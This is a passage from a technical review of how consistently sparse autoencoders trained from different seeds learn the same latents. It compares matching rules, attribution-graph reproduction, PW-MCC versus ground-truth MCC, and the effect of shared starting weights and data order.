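| Share of attribution graph reproduced, Li | 0.221 | 0.246 |

Nearest-neighbour matching raises these scores by 7% to 11% over one-to-one matching. A difference such as 0.435 versus 0.408 is too small to change whether two runs count as consistent, so both methods lead to the same conclusion here.

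An attribution graph records how strongly each latent in one layer influences each latent in the next. Each entry is the derivative of the later latent's encoder output, before TopK selects the active latents, with respect to the earlier latent's activation. If two runs had learned the same latents, renaming the latents of one run would turn its graph into the other's.

Li tested this on Pythia-70M using autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained from six seeds. The method expresses one run's encoder and decoder vectors in terms of another's, then measures how much of the original graph the resulting graph reproduces. A perfect score is 1, and a graph with no connections scores 0.

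Using several latents to represent one had a much larger effect than dropping the one-to-one restriction. The score rose from 0.246 with a single nearest vector to 0.336 with two, 0.463 with eight and 0.568 with up to 32. Only 20% of decoder directions had a single counterpart with a cosine of 0.9.

Some of that rise would occur even for unrelated dictionaries, because a combination of 32 vectors can partly fit almost any vector. By a rough estimate, the best 32 of 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions could reproduce between 40% and 65% of a given vector's squared length. The graph score would be lower, since both the encoder and decoder vectors have to fit. Li's combinations beat random ones with the same number of terms for every pair of runs, so they reflect some shared structure. Fitting combinations to a random dictionary in the same way would show how much of the rise comes from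 that structure.

Gerasimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the latents that rarely reappeared. In GPT-2, these latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80–81%), and the main directions they spanned were similar across runs. Some similarity is expected by chance in a region this large, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a typical direction's squared length.

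They also found that removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable latents are active less often. Explanations of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. The matched score weights stable and unstable latents equally, so a low score may exaggerate how much two runs differ in what they represent.

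Comparisons of matching rules predate sparse autoencoders. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues matched neurons between image-recognition networks trained from different random initial weights. They used one-to-one matching and a rule that could match several neurons to the same neuron, and they tried predicting each neuron's activation from a few neurons in the other network. Some neurons had individual counterparts in the other network, while others belonged to small groups that spanned similar subspaces in both networks even though the individual neurons differed. More recent autoencoder studies have found much the same pattern.

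### Agreement between encoder and decoder

Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the encoder and decoder give a latent the same partner seems demanding. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports results for this requirement separately from those for the cosine threshold, and the two differ widely. The experiment compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

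| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Also both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, the mean matched decoder cosine was only 0.454, but the two matchings agreed on two-thirds of the latents. According to the paper, this suggests that recognisable counterparts emerge before their directions become accurate.

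Part of the agreement between the two matchings may come from similarity between each autoencoder's own encoder and decoder vectors. If these vectors were the same, the two cosine matrices would be identical, and the matchings would agree on every latent even between unrelated dictionaries. In practice the vectors are separate, but training often starts with one set as a copy of the other, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. They may stay similar enough for the matchings to agree without identifying a shared feature. The right baseline would be the agreement measured on two unrelated dictionaries with the same encoder-decoder similarity.

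The runs in this experiment may also have had the same starting weights. The paper lists three example pairs from a related comparison, and in two of them the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With independent starting weights, the chance that a given pair would share a position is at most about 1 in 16,000. The percentages therefore measure the effect of additional data better than they measure agreement between independent runs.

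*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average maximum cosine, the fraction of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, and the fraction that passes Paulo and Belrose's full test. Reporting all three makes it easier to see whether a low count comes from the one-to-one rule, the encoder or the threshold. The paper excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less, because these have usually collapsed during training.

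### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Song and colleagues propose PW-MCC as a substitute for GT-MCC. They argue that when agreement between runs is low, an autoencoder is unlikely to be converging to a well-defined set of true features.

Their own experiment with surplus latents is an exception, with a GT-MCC of 0.95 but a PW-MCC of only 0.77. Low agreement can therefore mean that the dictionary is too wide rather than that its directions are wrong, and PW-MCC alone cannot distinguish the two.

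They also describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. The bound held in their experiments, including the one with too few latents, where PW-MCC was 0.60 and GT-MCC was 0.75, but it does not hold in general. The triangle inequality guarantees only that two accurate dictionaries of the right size agree with each other, so two inaccurate dictionaries could also agree.

Absorption gives a simple counterexample. Training favours sparse solutions, so two runs may both learn the absorbed pair from the earlier example, $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. Their PW-MCC would be 1, but their GT-MCC would be 0.854. If two features always occur together in fixed proportions, both runs can learn the same merged direction, and GT-MCC is even lower.

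If both decoders were frozen at the same random directions, PW-MCC would be exactly 1 and GT-MCC would be at chance. Milder versions of this problem are common, because anything that limits what an autoencoder can learn may also make the runs more alike. For example, choosing a design by agreement alone in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests would favour the ReLU autoencoders, which explained 83% of the variance in the activations, over TopK, which explained 89% at a similar number of active latents.

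Sharing starting weights also increases agreement. Li trained two further runs from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. One-to-one matching then reproduced 0.35 of the attribution graph, compared with 0.22 for runs with different starting weights.

Balagansky and colleagues developed SAE Match, which uses the Hungarian algorithm to follow features from one layer of a model to the next. They tested it on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they concluded that SAE Match's good results probably depend on this. Repeating the experiment on autoencoders with different seeds would test this conclusion.

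Keeping the data order fixed might have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose did this, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their runs were not fully independent. The agreement they report could be somewhat higher than it would be for two teams working separately.

Agreement is still informative because training does not automatically produce it. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning of a failure that explanation scores may not reveal, provided the dictionary is not too wide. The result does not show that the stable latents in a trained model are the model's true features.

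Reconstruction error can also appear to converge before independent runs learn similar decoder directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs with limited compute in which the error had apparently converged, but the similarity between decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests matched pairs by comparing the effect of removing a feature in one run with the effect of removing its partner in the other. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The test is more relevant than a cosine for editing a model through its latents, but a pair would also pass if both runs had learned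 the same merged feature.
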